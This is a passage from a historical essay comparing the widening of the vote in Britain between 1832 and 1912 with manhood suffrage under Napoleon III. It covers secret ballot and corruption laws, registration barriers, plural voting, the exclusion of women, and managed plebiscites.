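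Every bill still needed the consent of the House of Lords as the vote widened. In 1871 the peers rejected a bill for the secret ballot, and the following year they passed one only with an expiry date, so Parliament had to keep renewing it. In 1893 they rejected a bill for Irish self-government that the Commons had passed. They did give way on the franchise in 1832 and 1884. This gives some support to the traditional assumption, described in History of Parliament's *House of Lords reform* (2025), that the Commons became the superior House as the electoral system became more democratic.

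The Lords' veto mainly restrained Liberal governments, because the Conservatives had a permanent majority in the Lords by the late nineteenth century. Voters who elected a Conservative government could expect its programme to become law, but those who elected a Liberal one could expect this only when the peers thought resistance too dangerous.

The Lords misjudged the danger in 1909, when they rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. After two general elections and a threat to create new peers, like the threat that had ended the crisis of 1832, they accepted the Parliament Act of 1911. The Act removed their power to block money bills and limited them to delaying most other bills by about two years. Until then, for more than a quarter of a century after the third Reform Act, an elected majority could still need the agreement of men who had inherited their seats.

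### Voting in public

Until 1872 a voter named his candidate aloud, in front of officials and party observers. Polling usually took place at the town hall, in a market or sometimes in a church, according to Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016) in *An Introduction to Special Issue*. A clerk wrote down the choice beside the voter's name, address and occupation, so anyone could later look up how he had voted.

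A landlord could use the public record of votes to punish a tenant. After an election at Newark in 1829, the Duke of Newcastle gave notice to tenants who had voted against his candidate, and asked whether he could not do as he liked with his own property. Gladstone won his first seat there three years later with the duke's support. Dozens of tenants in west Wales lost their farms or received notice to quit after voting Liberal in 1868. Landlords did not have to do this often, because a few evictions warned everyone else.

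It is harder to say how many tenants had to be warned to vote with their landlord. Some shared his opinions or religion, or thought they owed him a vote in return for low rents in bad years. If a whole village voted with its landlord, the poll book doesn't show whether the villagers were loyal or afraid.

Public voting also made bribery safer for the briber, because an agent who paid a man for his vote could listen to him cast it. Candidates spent heavily on "treating" voters to food and drink, often in public houses hired for the campaign. Salmon (2022), in *The 1872 Secret Ballot and Multiple Member Seats*, notes that people increasingly associated open voting with bribery, intimidation and drunken disorder.

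Open voting still had respectable defenders, including Mill, who thought a voter had a duty to consider the public interest and should perform it "under the eye and criticism of the public". This argument is more attractive for a man with a secure income than for a tenant farmer. Mill would have to reply that the public could protect a tenant from his landlord by watching them both, which the Welsh evictions make hard to believe.

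Members' own positions seem to have influenced their views on ballot reform. *Unfinished Business*, Kasara and Mares's study of Britain and Germany, argues that the main division over clean elections was between politicians who could profit from buying or intimidating voters and those who could not. According to Teorell and colleagues' summary of the results, British members from areas where a few people owned most of the land had less interest in ballot reform because bribery cost them less. This is further evidence that landowners' power depended partly on the method of voting, and that their representatives knew this.

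### What the Ballot Act changed

The Ballot Act became law on 18 July 1872. A voter now received an official paper listing the candidates, marked it in private and put it in a sealed box. The Act also ended the public nomination meetings where crowds had shouted candidates down. History Today's *On the Ballot* (2022) quotes the government's promise that the Act would secure "the independence of the voter" and the "purity of elections".

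These two aims depend on different kinds of secrecy. To be independent, a voter must be able to hide his choice from his landlord. To stop bribery, the law must also prevent him from proving his choice to someone who has paid for it. The Act provided both kinds imperfectly. Men who could not read told an official how they wanted to vote, often with party agents in the room, and in a disputed election a court could trace a ballot paper to the man who had cast it. A nervous tenant might reasonably have feared that someone would find out how he voted.

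The best evidence on bribery comes from the political scientist Christopher Kam's *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections*, which collects bribe prices and candidates' spending from more than 500 elections between 1820 and 1906. Most of the information comes from losing candidates' petitions to overturn results, in which witnesses described who had paid whom. Kam estimates that the secret ballot halved the price of a bribe, bringing it below the level of wages.

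A price might fall that far because, once voting is secret, a man can take a candidate's money and vote for the other side. Suppose a candidate would pay £2 for a vote he could be sure of. If he expects only half the men he pays to keep their word, each payment is worth only £1 to him.

The secret ballot made corruption less effective at changing a man's vote, but a candidate could still see who came to the polling station. It therefore made sense to stop bribing opposing voters and spend the money on getting likely supporters to vote. Kam found that after 1872 candidates did spend a larger share of their money on treating and on paying people to turn out.

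Petitions are an imperfect source, because parties brought them only where they had lost, could afford a lawyer and had not bribed too openly themselves. But this selection would explain the fall in the price of bribes only if petitioners had begun to report cheaper bribes after 1872 for some other reason.

There is less direct evidence about the landlords. Teorell and colleagues describe a study of Chile, which introduced an official secret ballot in 1958. Support for right-wing parties fell, and so did the price of land, because an estate no longer came with its workers' votes. The same test would be harder to run in Britain, since falling grain prices began to lower land values within a few years of the Ballot Act.

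### Spending limits and penalties

The election of 1880 was expensive, and candidates had to pay for it themselves. The Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883 limited what each could spend. In an English borough with up to 2,000 voters, the limit was £350. In a larger one it was £380, plus £30 for every complete thousand voters above 2,000, so a candidate in a borough with 5,000 voters could spend £470. The county limits were nearly twice as high. Personal expenses and the official costs of holding the election did not count towards the limit.

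Every candidate had to appoint a single agent to handle the money and declare it afterwards. The Act restricted the number of paid helpers and banned payments for taking voters to the poll. Someone convicted of bribery or treating could go to prison for a year and lose the vote for seven. A candidate found personally guilty lost his seat and could never represent that constituency again. If only his agents were guilty, he still lost the seat and could not stand there for seven years. A rich man who could once ignore what his agents did now had a strong reason to supervise them.

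Declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in 1880 to about £1 million in 1885, although registered voters rose from roughly 3 million to 5.7 million. Spending per voter fell from over 11 shillings to less than 4. Judges unseated members for more than a dozen constituencies after the 1880 election, but for only about three after the 1885 election.

Both comparisons need some caution. Candidates had more reason to hide their spending after 1883 than before. A petition was expensive and could expose wrongdoing on the petitioner's own side, so a fall in successful petitions need not mean an equal fall in corruption. *Election petition cases*, published in the Solicitors' Journal in July 1886, lists recent rulings. A party could not give refreshments to its workers or hire men to keep order at meetings, but a school feast given in line with local custom was not corrupt treating. According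 to one judgment, a candidate did not have to declare money paid before his party had selected him. A wealthy man could be generous to a town for years before an election and still stay within the limit.

In his 1962 history of electoral corruption, Cornelius O'Leary judged the Act favourably. *'The Elimination of Corrupt Practices in British Elections'?* (2008) set out to reassess that judgement.

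### Whether larger electorates did the work instead

Reform might have reduced bribery even without these laws. Buying 200 votes could decide an election in a borough of 500 voters but would rarely do so in one of 5,000. Lizzeri and Persico's model of reform relies on much the same reasoning, and they quote the historian Charles Seymour, who wrote in 1915 that wider voting had changed "the very nature of electioneering", from buying a constituency to winning it with promises of legislation.

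However, *The Market for Votes in Victorian Britain* (2008), a conference paper, used price data to find that electoral corruption declined independently of the growth of the electorate, and that earlier changes to the rules on petitions were the critical factor. The best-known change came in 1868, when judges replaced committees of MPs in deciding disputed elections. If this is right, Seymour gave the Reform Acts too much credit for cleaner elections and the courts too little.

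Aidt and Jensen offer a third explanation in *From Open to Secret Ballot*. Rising incomes, the growth of towns and better schooling made votes more expensive and voters harder to control. As the old system became less useful to politicians, they grew more willing to abolish it. On this view, the Ballot Act was partly a result of the decline in vote buying. But economic growth is too gradual to explain why the price of a vote suddenly halved in 1872, and it should have raised the price. These changes may explain why Parliament passed the Act, which then brought the price down.

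The effect of the 1883 Act is harder to isolate. Between the elections of 1880 and 1885, Parliament limited campaign spending, added millions of voters and abolished dozens of small boroughs, some of them notoriously corrupt. Total spending fell even though a larger electorate would normally raise it, so the limits probably caused most of the fall. But spending per voter would have fallen somewhat even without the limits, because a hall or a newspaper advertisement costs the same however many people it reaches. The by-elections between late 1883 and the autumn of 1885 would offer a better test, because candidates fought them under the new rules but with the old voters and boundaries.

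### Laws that landowners did not want

Landed families could keep their seats in Parliament and still lose on policy. In 1846 a House full of landed members repealed the Corn Laws, which had supported farm prices and therefore rents. Manufacturers and working people had campaigned together for repeal, and most Conservative members voted against it, defying their own prime minister, Sir Robert Peel. Lizzeri and Persico take repeal as a sign that policy had moved towards the commercial and urban part of the elite.

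Someone who thinks little power had moved could answer that Peel gave up the grain duties to protect the landed constitution from a more dangerous attack, and that repeal cost landowners little for thirty years because grain prices held up. Members' votes before the 1868 election do not show much fear of the new electorate either. Berlinski and Dewan compared how members voted in 1866 and 1867 on abolishing church rates, a widely unpopular local tax that supported the Church of England. Members whose constituencies were about to gain the most voters were no more likely to change their position. But they did not know until late in 1867 how many voters they would gain, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they behaved once the new men could vote.

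The period after 1875 is a better test. Railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Europe, and by the mid-1890s wheat sold in Britain for less than half its price in the early 1870s. Rents fell sharply in the grain-growing counties. When prices collapsed in 1815, Parliament protected landowners with a new Corn Law. This time Germany and France raised grain tariffs, but Britain did not, even though the Conservatives were in office for most of the twenty years after 1886. Townspeople ate bread made from imported grain, and a party that proposed to tax that grain would have lost many of their votes.

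Landowners also lost local power in 1888, when a Conservative government transferred most of the administrative work of the county magistrates, who were largely gentry, to elected councils. In 1894 a Liberal government introduced a graduated tax on inherited estates, with a top rate of 8 percent. Basu and colleagues point out that land is easier to assess and tax than financial wealth, since nobody can hide or move it, so landowners had particular reason to fear poorer voters.

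Many landed families would have become poorer under any franchise, because voters did not cause the fall in grain prices. With lower rents, fewer of them could afford an unpaid career in politics. But the wider electorate helps to explain why Parliament, which had once protected their incomes, let them fall.

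## Who had no vote after 1884

Most British adults still could not vote after 1884. In a 1965 article on the franchise between 1885 and 1918, Neal Blewett estimated that about 60 percent of adult men had the vote. He blamed the registration system as well as the law for excluding the rest. His estimate challenged some historians who had written as if nearly every man had the vote by 1914.

The Liberal government's figures for its 1912 franchise bill agree with him. The Socialist Party of Great Britain's *The "Reform Bill"* reports them as 12,032,000 men over twenty-one and 7,409,986 voters, or 62 percent of the men. This count seems already to exclude second votes. The Spectator (1912) puts the plural and university votes the bill would have abolished at 574,614, and adding them back gives a register of 7,984,600 names, which is plausible because the 1910 register had 7.7 million. The true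 share was probably a little below 62 percent, because some men appeared twice in the same constituency under different qualifications. According to Hansard (1910), a minister admitted that the number of duplicates was unknown.

In 1912, twenty-eight years after the third Reform Act, about 4.6 million men still had no vote. By then the United States had overtaken Britain in industry and Germany was building a rival fleet. If the claim about supremacy is right, we might expect rulers to share more power as rivals appear. Parliament curbed the powers of the House of Lords in 1911, but it passed no Act to widen the franchise between 1884 and 1918.

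### How a man qualified

The Act of 1884 left most of the older qualifications in place. The Liberal politician Sir Charles Dilke once counted twenty separate franchises. The table lists the main ones, with the number of entries on the registers of England and Wales in 1902.

| Qualification | Main condition | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Living in a separate dwelling of any value, or occupying land or business premises worth £10 a year | 4,800,309 |
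| Ownership (mainly counties) | A freehold worth 40 shillings a year, or certain other holdings worth at least £5 | 493,694 |
| Lodger | Rooms worth £10 a year unfurnished | 126,315 |
| Ancient right | Older borough rights that survived the Act of 1832 | 26,038 |

Graduates of some universities could also vote in their university's constituency. A man whose house came with his job could vote as an occupier, as long as his employer did not live there too.

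A single room could count as a separate dwelling, so a poor man might qualify as a householder. But if his landlord lived in the building and controlled the passages and front door, the tenant usually counted as a lodger. A lodger had to claim his vote every year, and lost it for the year if he moved to another house, even next door.

In Hansard's *Motion for Leave*, an 1893 debate on registration, a London member described a man who owned two houses. He lived in one with his lodgers and let the other in separate tenements. When he moved from the first house to the second, his lodgers became tenants and his tenants became lodgers. None of them had moved, but they all had to wait nearly two years to get back on the register. The courts later made this less likely. In a ruling quoted in Hansard's *Registration of Voters*, judges held that tenants whose landlord lived in the house were lodgers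 only if he also kept some distinct control over it.

### A labourer who moves house

An occupier had to hold his qualification for the twelve months up to 15 July. Parish officers published a list on 1 August, and a lawyer called a revising barrister heard claims and objections in the autumn. The register came into force on 1 January and lasted a year.

Suppose a labourer with a vote in Southwark moves on 29 September 1890 to a house in Deptford, a different parliamentary borough. By 15 July 1891 he has lived there for only nine and a half months, so he does not qualify until 15 July 1892. He can vote in Deptford from 1 January 1893, two years and three months after he moved. If he had moved on 16 July 1890, he would have missed the 1891 deadline by a day and waited almost two and a half years.

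These figures, which reformers often quoted, measure only the wait for a vote at the new address. The labourer had lived in Southwark until after 15 July 1890, so he was still on its register for 1891 and could have gone back to vote if he had the time and the fare. He was on no register in 1892, when a general election took place in July.

Under these rules, a man who moved once between constituencies missed one year's register, whatever the date of the move. A man who moved to a new constituency every September would never get on the register. But a householder who moved straight to another house in the same borough kept his vote.

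In the 1893 debate, a Conservative who opposed making registration much easier said that 25 to 30 percent of London's voters moved in a year. The share missing from each register was smaller than that, because many of these men must have moved within the same borough.

Even a man who had not moved house could lose his vote. Henry Fowler, the minister who introduced the bill of 1893, complained that a landlord could stop his employees from voting by failing to pay the rates before 20 July. The accuracy of the lists depended largely on party agents, who objected to their opponents' supporters in bulk, knowing that some would not defend their claims. An artisan who went to court to defend his claim lost a day's wages. George Howell, a Liberal member, pointed out in Hansard's *Parliamentary Franchise* that a barrister had to strike off a man who failed to answer an objection. Yet the barrister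 could not add a name that the overseers had left out by mistake, even if both parties' agents asked him to.

### Which men were missing

The bill of 1912 would have added about 2.5 million men by reducing the qualifying period to six months and keeping the register up to date. According to Hansard, Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, told the Commons that the only two new classes of voter it created were male servants living in their employers' houses and sons living with their fathers or other relatives. On his account, the other men it would add already qualified in law but could not get or stay on the register.

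Harcourt was trying to make the bill seem modest, and he did not say how many sons it would add. A grown son living at home had no separate dwelling, so he could vote only as a lodger renting a room from his father. The £10 minimum came to about 3s. 10d. a week for an unfurnished room, which many working-class families could not have charged a son. Sons at home may therefore have made up a large part of the 2.5 million.

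The lodger franchise did little for other single men. In 1902, lodgers made up only about one in forty-three register entries in England and Wales. Two men who shared rooms could both qualify only if the rooms were worth £20, and a third man sharing them could not qualify.

Another group lived in cubicles provided by their employers. Hansard records a member's estimate in 1899 that a Court of Appeal decision had deprived about 100,000 of them of a vote. Soldiers in barracks faced much the same problem, because a bed in a shared room was not a separate dwelling. The regular army had about 250,000 men just before the war, roughly half of them in Britain and Ireland. Some were under twenty-one or had married quarters, so barracks probably kept no more than about 100,000 men from voting. The state depended on these soldiers for its defence but did not offer them the vote in return.

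A man also lost his vote if he had received poor relief in the twelve months before 15 July. From 1885 this no longer applied to men who had received only medical help, as Higginbotham explains in *Poor Relief Disfranchisement*. Relief received both before and after 15 July could keep a man off two annual registers. If he received it throughout July 1912, he was left off the registers for 1913 and 1914 and could not vote again until January 1915.

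Industrial disputes could have the same effect. Howell described miners in County Durham who lost their votes for at least two years after their employers evicted them during a dispute. In 1912 another member asked what the government would do for men who had taken poor relief because of recent labour troubles. According to Hansard's *Franchise and Registration Bill*, the minister replied that the new bill would help such men in future, but that he could do nothing for them that year.

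About 2.1 million men would still have had no vote under the bill. Even these estimates may have been too low. In 1917 ministers expected their new bill to add about 2 million men to the register, according to Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill*, but the 1918 register had almost 5 million more men than the 1912 register. Population growth and votes for servicemen under twenty-one explain only part of the difference.

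### Men with several votes

A man could vote in every constituency where he qualified, though only once in each. A merchant might vote where he lived and again in the borough where he had an office, provided he lived within seven miles of it, or within twenty-five miles for the City of London. Property in another county could give him a third vote, and a degree could give him a fourth. General elections lasted about four weeks, so he had time to travel between constituencies.

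According to Hansard, a Liberal member gave the Commons some extreme examples of plural voting in April 1910. The City of London had 3,865 inhabited houses and 23,500 occupation voters. Four brothers who owned offices and depots around London had cast 120 votes between them at the last election. One man had voted in six constituencies on a single day, the first and last 276 miles apart.

The official total for 1912 was 525,000 plural votes and 49,614 university votes, according to the West Coast Times (1912). Together they made up about 7 percent of the register. The total counts extra votes rather than men, so a man with six votes is counted five times.

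Most people assumed that plural voters favoured the Conservatives, but it is uncertain how many seats they decided. The same speaker listed sixty-nine English county seats where the Conservative majority was smaller than the number of ownership voters. Together, these seats had about 156,000 ownership voters and Conservative majorities totalling just under 80,000. If all the ownership voters voted, about three-quarters of them would have had to vote Conservative to produce majorities of that size. Many of them were also not plural voters, because they lived in the constituency and had no other vote. Plural votes probably decided some of these seats, but the speaker's figures do not show that they decided most.

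Opponents of reform replied that members represented places, and that a man with a factory in one town and a house in another had interests in both. Harcourt answered that the law did not measure a man's stake in the country. A landowner who owned a whole borough but occupied nothing there had no vote in it. A small tenant whose holding crossed a county boundary had two votes, and a manufacturer who turned his firm into a limited company lost the vote it had given him. Harcourt was right that the rules were arbitrary, but rich men were still much more likely to have premises in two constituencies.

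Harcourt thought this was an accident of the boundaries drawn in 1885. A speaker in Hansard's *Plural Voting Bill* disagreed, at least about Wimbledon, which had 4,000 plural voters. He said Parliament had deliberately adjusted the boundaries so that they could vote there. By 1906 the law barred plural voting in town and county council elections. The Commons passed a bill that year to extend the ban to parliamentary elections, but the Lords rejected it.

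Even among men with one vote each, influence could vary with the size of the constituency. In 1912 Canterbury had 4,000 voters and Walthamstow had 45,000, and each elected one member of Parliament.

### Women

No woman could vote in a parliamentary election, whatever she owned or earned. Single women who paid rates had been able to vote for town councils since 1869, and an Act of 1894 confirmed local votes for some married women. In the penny suffrage pamphlet *The Civil Rights of Women*, McLaren wrote that women could vote for every local governing body and stand for most of them. Some women helped to decide how their town spent its rates but had no say over national taxes. Since Parliament already trusted these women to vote locally, it was hard to argue that they lacked the capacity to vote in national elections.

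The government left women out of the bill of 1912 but promised that members could propose adding them. Adding them on the same terms as men would have created 10.5 million more voters. Harcourt doubted that the House would accept so many, and warned that giving the vote to a few women with property would soon lead to giving it to the rest. The Evening Post's *New Franchise* (1912) reports that Sir Arthur Markham, a Liberal, called the bill an insult to educated women because it admitted three million men who, in his view, should never vote. In January 1913 the Speaker indicated that adding women would change the bill so much that the government would have to start again. The government withdrew the bill, so the 2.5 million men it would have enfranchised did not get the vote either.

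The Socialist Party of Great Britain mocked Liberal employers who made fortunes from women's work in the mills but thought women unfit to vote. Women's exclusion shows how long a government could rely on people's work without giving them a vote.

### Whether exclusion followed class

James Stansfeld, a Liberal, told the Commons in 1891 that the long qualifying period meant "wholesale disfranchisement of the working classes". The historians Colin Matthew, Ross McKibbin and John Kay similarly argued in 1976 that most of the men without a vote were working class, according to Davis's summary in *The Enfranchisement of the Urban Poor in Late-Victorian Britain*. They found that industrial boroughs registered the smallest share of their men and prosperous county towns the largest.

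In 1983 Duncan Tanner argued instead that the system mainly excluded young, unmarried men of every class. His article is one of three works that Thorpe (2011) cites on this dispute. A man usually got the vote when he married and took a house, so many men without the vote would get it later. Moving was also a problem for men outside the working class. Methodist ministers, for example, changed posts every three years, always in September, and Fowler said that thousands of people lost votes in such ways.

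The number of workers without a vote and the comparison between towns don't establish whether class affected a man's chance of having a vote. If four men in five were working class, four in five of those without a vote would be workers even if class made no difference. Industrial boroughs also attracted young men looking for work and lodgings, so low registration there could reflect age rather than class. Historians could get better evidence by matching the 1911 census to the electoral register, then comparing registration among workers and middle-class men of the same age and marital status.

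Some of the rules depended on wealth. A clerk's son was more likely than a labourer's to have a room worth £10 a year, and a middle-class man seldom needed poor relief. Age and mobility probably explain more of the exclusion, but poverty made men more likely to be excluded, and for longer.

Even a strong class bias in the franchise would have left workers with most of the votes. If workers were 80 percent of all men and 90 percent of those without a vote, about 43 percent of workers would have had no vote, compared with 19 percent of other men. Workers would still have made up nearly three-quarters of the voters. The Socialist Party of Great Britain, which called the bill of 1912 a fraud, thought there were already enough working-class voters to defeat the capitalist class.

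If class mainly determined who was excluded, we could still call the Reform Acts a democratization, but a limited one, because they gave power to the more settled and prosperous workers while keeping out many of the poorest. If exclusion depended mainly on age and mobility, most men could expect to vote for much of their lives and politicians had to consider voters from every class, so "democratization" describes the change among men much better.

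No woman could vote in parliamentary elections, so on either view fewer than one adult in three could vote in 1912. Britain had become much more democratic since 1832 but was not yet a democracy. It could still be a counterexample to the claim about supremacy, because millions of men had gained the vote by 1884.

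## France under Napoleon III: votes for all men without control of government

France gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1848, seventy years before Britain did. For most of the next twenty-two years, though, the legislature they elected could neither choose nor dismiss ministers. A much larger share of men could vote in France in the 1860s than in Britain in 1912, but British voters had far more control over who governed them.

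### From revolution to coup

Under the monarchy that fell in February 1848, a man had to pay a certain amount in tax to vote, and in 1839 only about 200,000 men qualified. The new republic gave the vote to more than 9 million men, according to the French schools site Kartable. That December they elected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, as president with about three-quarters of the vote.

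The National Assembly soon reduced the electorate. A law of 31 May 1850 raised the required period of residence from six months to three years, which a man had to prove from tax records. According to a summary in The Spectator, the interior minister, Baroche, argued that the six-month rule gave too much weight to a "floating mass" with no interest in local affairs. The same issue noted that French urban workers habitually moved from place to place. About three in ten voters, some 3 million men, lost the vote, including six in ten in Paris. Disraeli's bill of March 1867 initially included milder versions of these residence and tax conditions.

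Extending the vote solves Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment problem only if the elite cannot take the vote back. The French Assembly took it back from 3 million men after about two years, so the vote had protected them no better than a promise would have. Engels, in *Letters From France*, wrote that June that "the people of Paris have not moved" and that French workers were again "without votes, without muskets". The army had crushed a workers' rising in Paris in June 1848, so workers had good reason not to attempt another.

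The men who lost the vote under the law of May 1850 got it back from President Louis-Napoleon, who needed allies against the Assembly. The constitution barred him from standing for a second term, and the Assembly had refused to change it. In the autumn of 1851 it also refused his request to repeal the May 1850 law. On 2 December he seized power with the army's help, dissolved the Assembly and restored manhood suffrage by decree. The repression that followed affected more than 25,000 people, according to *La légitimité du Second Empire Français dans les années 1850* (Rousellier, 2005).

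This fits Llavador and Oxoby's argument that a conservative ruler may prefer a very wide electorate because rural voters will outvote his opponents in the towns. Louis-Napoleon's later election results support it, since his government did best in the countryside and worst in Paris.

### The three plebiscites

Less than three weeks after the coup, voters voted yes or no on keeping Louis-Napoleon in power and letting him write a constitution. A year later they voted on making him emperor, as Napoleon III. In the third plebiscite, in 1870, they voted on whether to approve the liberal reforms he had made since 1860.

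| Date | Question | Yes | No | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 December 1851 | Keep Louis-Napoleon in power and let him write a constitution | 7,481,231 | 647,292 | 92.0% |
| 21–22 November 1852 | Restore the Empire | 7,824,189 | 253,145 | 96.9% |
| 8 May 1870 | Approve the reforms made since 1860 | 7,350,142 | 1,538,825 | 82.7% |

The authorities printed only "yes" ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote "no" had to supply his own. Opponents such as Victor Hugo also disputed the count of 1851. But the wording of the questions would have been a problem even in an honest vote. By the vote of December 1851, Louis-Napoleon had already dissolved the Assembly, and nobody had told voters what would replace him if they rejected him. In 1870 a man who liked the reforms but wanted a republic could not vote for the reforms without also endorsing the Empire.

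Price (2001), in *The management of elections*, quotes Louis-Napoleon's promise that if the people lost confidence in him they need only vote against him, and that he would "always respect the people's judgement". But he decided when to hold a plebiscite and what to ask, which weakens any claim by his supporters that French voters controlled their ruler more directly than British voters did. Price adds that every legislative election was in effect another vote on the regime, which gave the government a strong reason to make sure that it did not lose.

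### What the deputies could do

Under the *Constitution du 14 janvier 1852*, only the head of state could propose laws. Ministers answered to him alone and could not sit in the elected chamber, the Corps législatif. Its 261 deputies voted on bills and taxes in a three-month session each year. They could amend a bill only if the Council of State, a body of officials who drafted the laws, accepted the change. Newspapers could report debates only by reprinting the official minutes.

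The government could also bypass the chamber on some important questions. The *Sénatus-consulte du 25 décembre 1852* (Consulta Online), a decree of the Senate, let the Emperor change tariffs by treaty and order public works by decree. It also gave deputies a monthly salary during sessions.

By the end of 1852, France had adopted five of the Chartists' six points, at least on paper. All men could vote, the ballot was secret, deputies were paid and did not have to own property, and each represented about 35,000 voters. The exception was annual elections, since deputies sat for six years. The Chartists had wanted these reforms because they assumed that whoever controlled the House of Commons would control the government, but in France control of the elected chamber did not bring control of the government.

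### How the government won elections

In each district the government backed an official candidate, paid his expenses, and had the local administration run his campaign. Archives d'Indre-et-Loire's *La candidature officielle sous le Second Empire* contains two letters that show the chain of command in the 1863 election. One is from the interior minister to the prefect, who ran the department for the central government, and the other is from the prefect to the mayors, whom the government also appointed. Karl Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), wrote that the executive commanded more than half a million officials and stressed how many livelihoods depended on it.

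The anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon complained of other devices in an essay available in translation from Libertarian Labyrinth (2023): arbitrary districts, limits on distributing ballots and the oath of loyalty that candidates had to swear. The limits on ballots hurt the opposition because no official ballot listed all the candidates, so voters relied on slips that each side handed out. The oath divided the republicans. Proudhon turned down an offer to stand in 1852 because he thought a seat useless, but by 1857 many democrats were, in his words, "tired of doing nothing and being nothing".

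The way district boundaries were drawn could decide whether the opposition won a seat. Suppose a town has 30,000 voters, 20,000 of them against the government, and the surrounding countryside has 75,000, 15,000 of them against. The area elects three deputies, each from a district of 35,000 voters. If one district contains the whole town and 5,000 country voters, the opposition has about 21,000 votes there and wins the seat. If each district instead combines a third of the town with a third of the countryside, the opposition has fewer than 12,000 votes in each and wins no seats.

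Newspapers might have exposed some of this, but a decree of February 1852 required political papers to get permission to publish and let the government suspend them after two warnings. The law also banned unauthorized associations of more than twenty people. In 1864 the government used that law against Louis-Antoine Garnier-Pagès and twelve other men who had met to prepare an election circular advising provincial voters. The police seized their papers and a court fined each of them about £20.

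*The Recent State Trial in France*, in the Spectator, described the prosecution as perfectly logical. In theory, the Emperor obeyed the nation but no party within it, so he had to prevent parties from forming. A voter on his own would usually follow the authorities' guidance, but he might resist if he knew that others were organizing. The article even argued that the court had applied the spirit of the law, because a committee of thirteen in Paris could soon have had branches all over France. If so, the law itself made a national opposition party nearly impossible.

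### The case for a half-liberal Empire

Rousellier argues that historians have taken the constitution too literally. Deputies could say little in public, but in private committees they often changed bills substantially with the help of members of the Council of State. In 1858, after an attempt to kill the Emperor, the government proposed a law giving it exceptional powers against its opponents. The committee added an expiry date, and in debate the government's spokesman had to promise not to use the law against people who did not seek to overthrow the regime. The law affected about 400 republicans, many of whom were free within a year. Rousellier thinks that ministers would have gone much further without these limits.

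In 1856 the deputies and the chambers of commerce even forced the government to withdraw a bill for freer trade. This is Rousellier's most impressive example, but the Emperor eventually got his way. In January 1860 he used the power that the Senate had given him in 1852 to sign a commercial treaty with Britain that lowered French tariffs. The deputies could obstruct a policy only as long as he chose to pursue it through legislation.

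Official candidates did not always depend on the government either. Prefects often chose local notables who could have won without help, and some had supported the old monarchy or the republic. Rousellier quotes a republican deputy who recalled colleagues saying that the government "preferred to triumph with us than to be beaten against us". He also thinks that most voters could back an opponent or stay at home without fear of punishment, though civil servants risked their promotion. In this respect, French voters may have been freer than tenants in west Wales in 1868.

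All this is good evidence that the Emperor shared some power with a social elite, but weaker evidence that he shared it with voters, because a deputy who changed a bill in a closed committee did not have to explain himself to them.

### Growing opposition and the habit of voting

The opposition grew despite managed elections. It won about 11 percent of the vote in 1857, 26 percent in 1863 and 44 percent in 1869, when it took roughly three-quarters of the vote in Paris. Even in 1869 it won only about a quarter of the seats.

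The Emperor gave way in stages. He let newspapers print full debates from 1861, and late that year, when the state was short of money, he gave up his power to authorize extra spending by decree. In 1868 he relaxed the controls on newspapers and public meetings, and in 1869 he let deputies propose laws. In January 1870 he appointed a ministry under Émile Ollivier, a former republican opponent who had support in the chamber. Rousellier thinks these reforms brought the bargaining of the 1850s into the open. The growing opposition vote probably mattered too. But the concession over spending is the best evidence for the claim about dependence, because the Emperor made it when he needed investors and taxpayers to trust him.

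The new constitution made ministers responsible but let the Emperor keep his right to appeal directly to the people. The Empire collapsed before anyone could find out how these provisions would work together. Prussia defeated the French army in September 1870, four months after 83 percent of voters had approved the reforms.

Voters may still have learned something from these elections. From 1852 every commune had its own polling station, so voters no longer had to travel to the main town of the canton. Geagea (2022), in *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire*, quotes the historian Maurice Agulhon's view that this made voting familiar and gradually educated voters as citizens. Turnout in legislative elections rose from 61 percent in 1852 to 73 percent in 1863. *The Voters’ Choice* describes another habit of French voters, insisting on their right to reject the candidates that governments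 and parties offered them.

The Third Republic, which replaced the Empire, inherited these voters. In 1874 a committee of its Assembly proposed electoral rules that would have excluded about 3 million men, as many as the law of 1850 had. The Spectator wrote that universal suffrage, once granted, could "never, in a society devoted to equality, be safely withdrawn". That had not been true in 1850, but this time nearly all men kept the vote. In 1877 President MacMahon dismissed a republican prime minister, called an election and used the prefects to support his candidates. Voters elected a republican majority anyway, and he gave way.

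Twenty years of practice may have helped voters to resist in 1877. But the defeat of 1870 had also discredited the Bonapartists, and voters could now follow organized republican leaders, whom the Empire had tried hard to suppress.

### France and Britain around 1865

The table compares the two countries just before the second Reform Act and the last French reforms.

| Measure | France | Britain |
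|---|---|---|
| Who could vote | Nearly all men over 21 | Fewer than one man in five |
| Could voters remove the government? | Only by a plebiscite that the Emperor chose to hold | Yes, by electing a House of Commons that would vote it out |
| Could opponents organize? | Not nationally without permission | Yes, through parties, newspapers and public meetings |

British voters had real power over who governed. Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution* (1867), treated choosing and dismissing the government as the most important job of the House of Commons. In 1841 and 1859, governments failed to win a majority at a general election, and the new House soon removed them. Bribery and voting in public distorted the choice, and some seats were not contested. British ministers could try to ban a meeting, as they did at Hyde Park in 1866, but the league that had called it kept campaigning.

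Voters can therefore have less power in a country where more people can vote, and the number of voters can rise while their power falls. The decree of December 1851 restored the vote to about 3 million Frenchmen, more than three times as many men as the British Act of 1867 enfranchised. But the 10 million voters of 1852 had less control over their government than the 7 million who kept the vote under the law of 1850. Those 7 million could still have elected an Assembly that made its own laws.

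The figures are a better guide to change within Britain, where the Commons could dismiss a ministry throughout 1832 to 1884. Each new voter therefore gained a share in an existing power. Disraeli's government lost the first general election after the 1867 Act and resigned before the new House met. Interpreting the French figures also requires checking what an election could decide and who could campaign in it.

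France also complicates the claim about supremacy. Napoleon III concentrated power at home although France had strong rivals abroad, so a ruler can concentrate power without supremacy. But after 1877 France had both manhood suffrage and a government that voters could remove, forty years before Britain gave nearly all men the vote. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that France reached this point after a crushing defeat, while Britain, with its navy still unmatched, was content to widen the vote more slowly.

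## Ireland and Jamaica: restriction and coercion under the same Parliament

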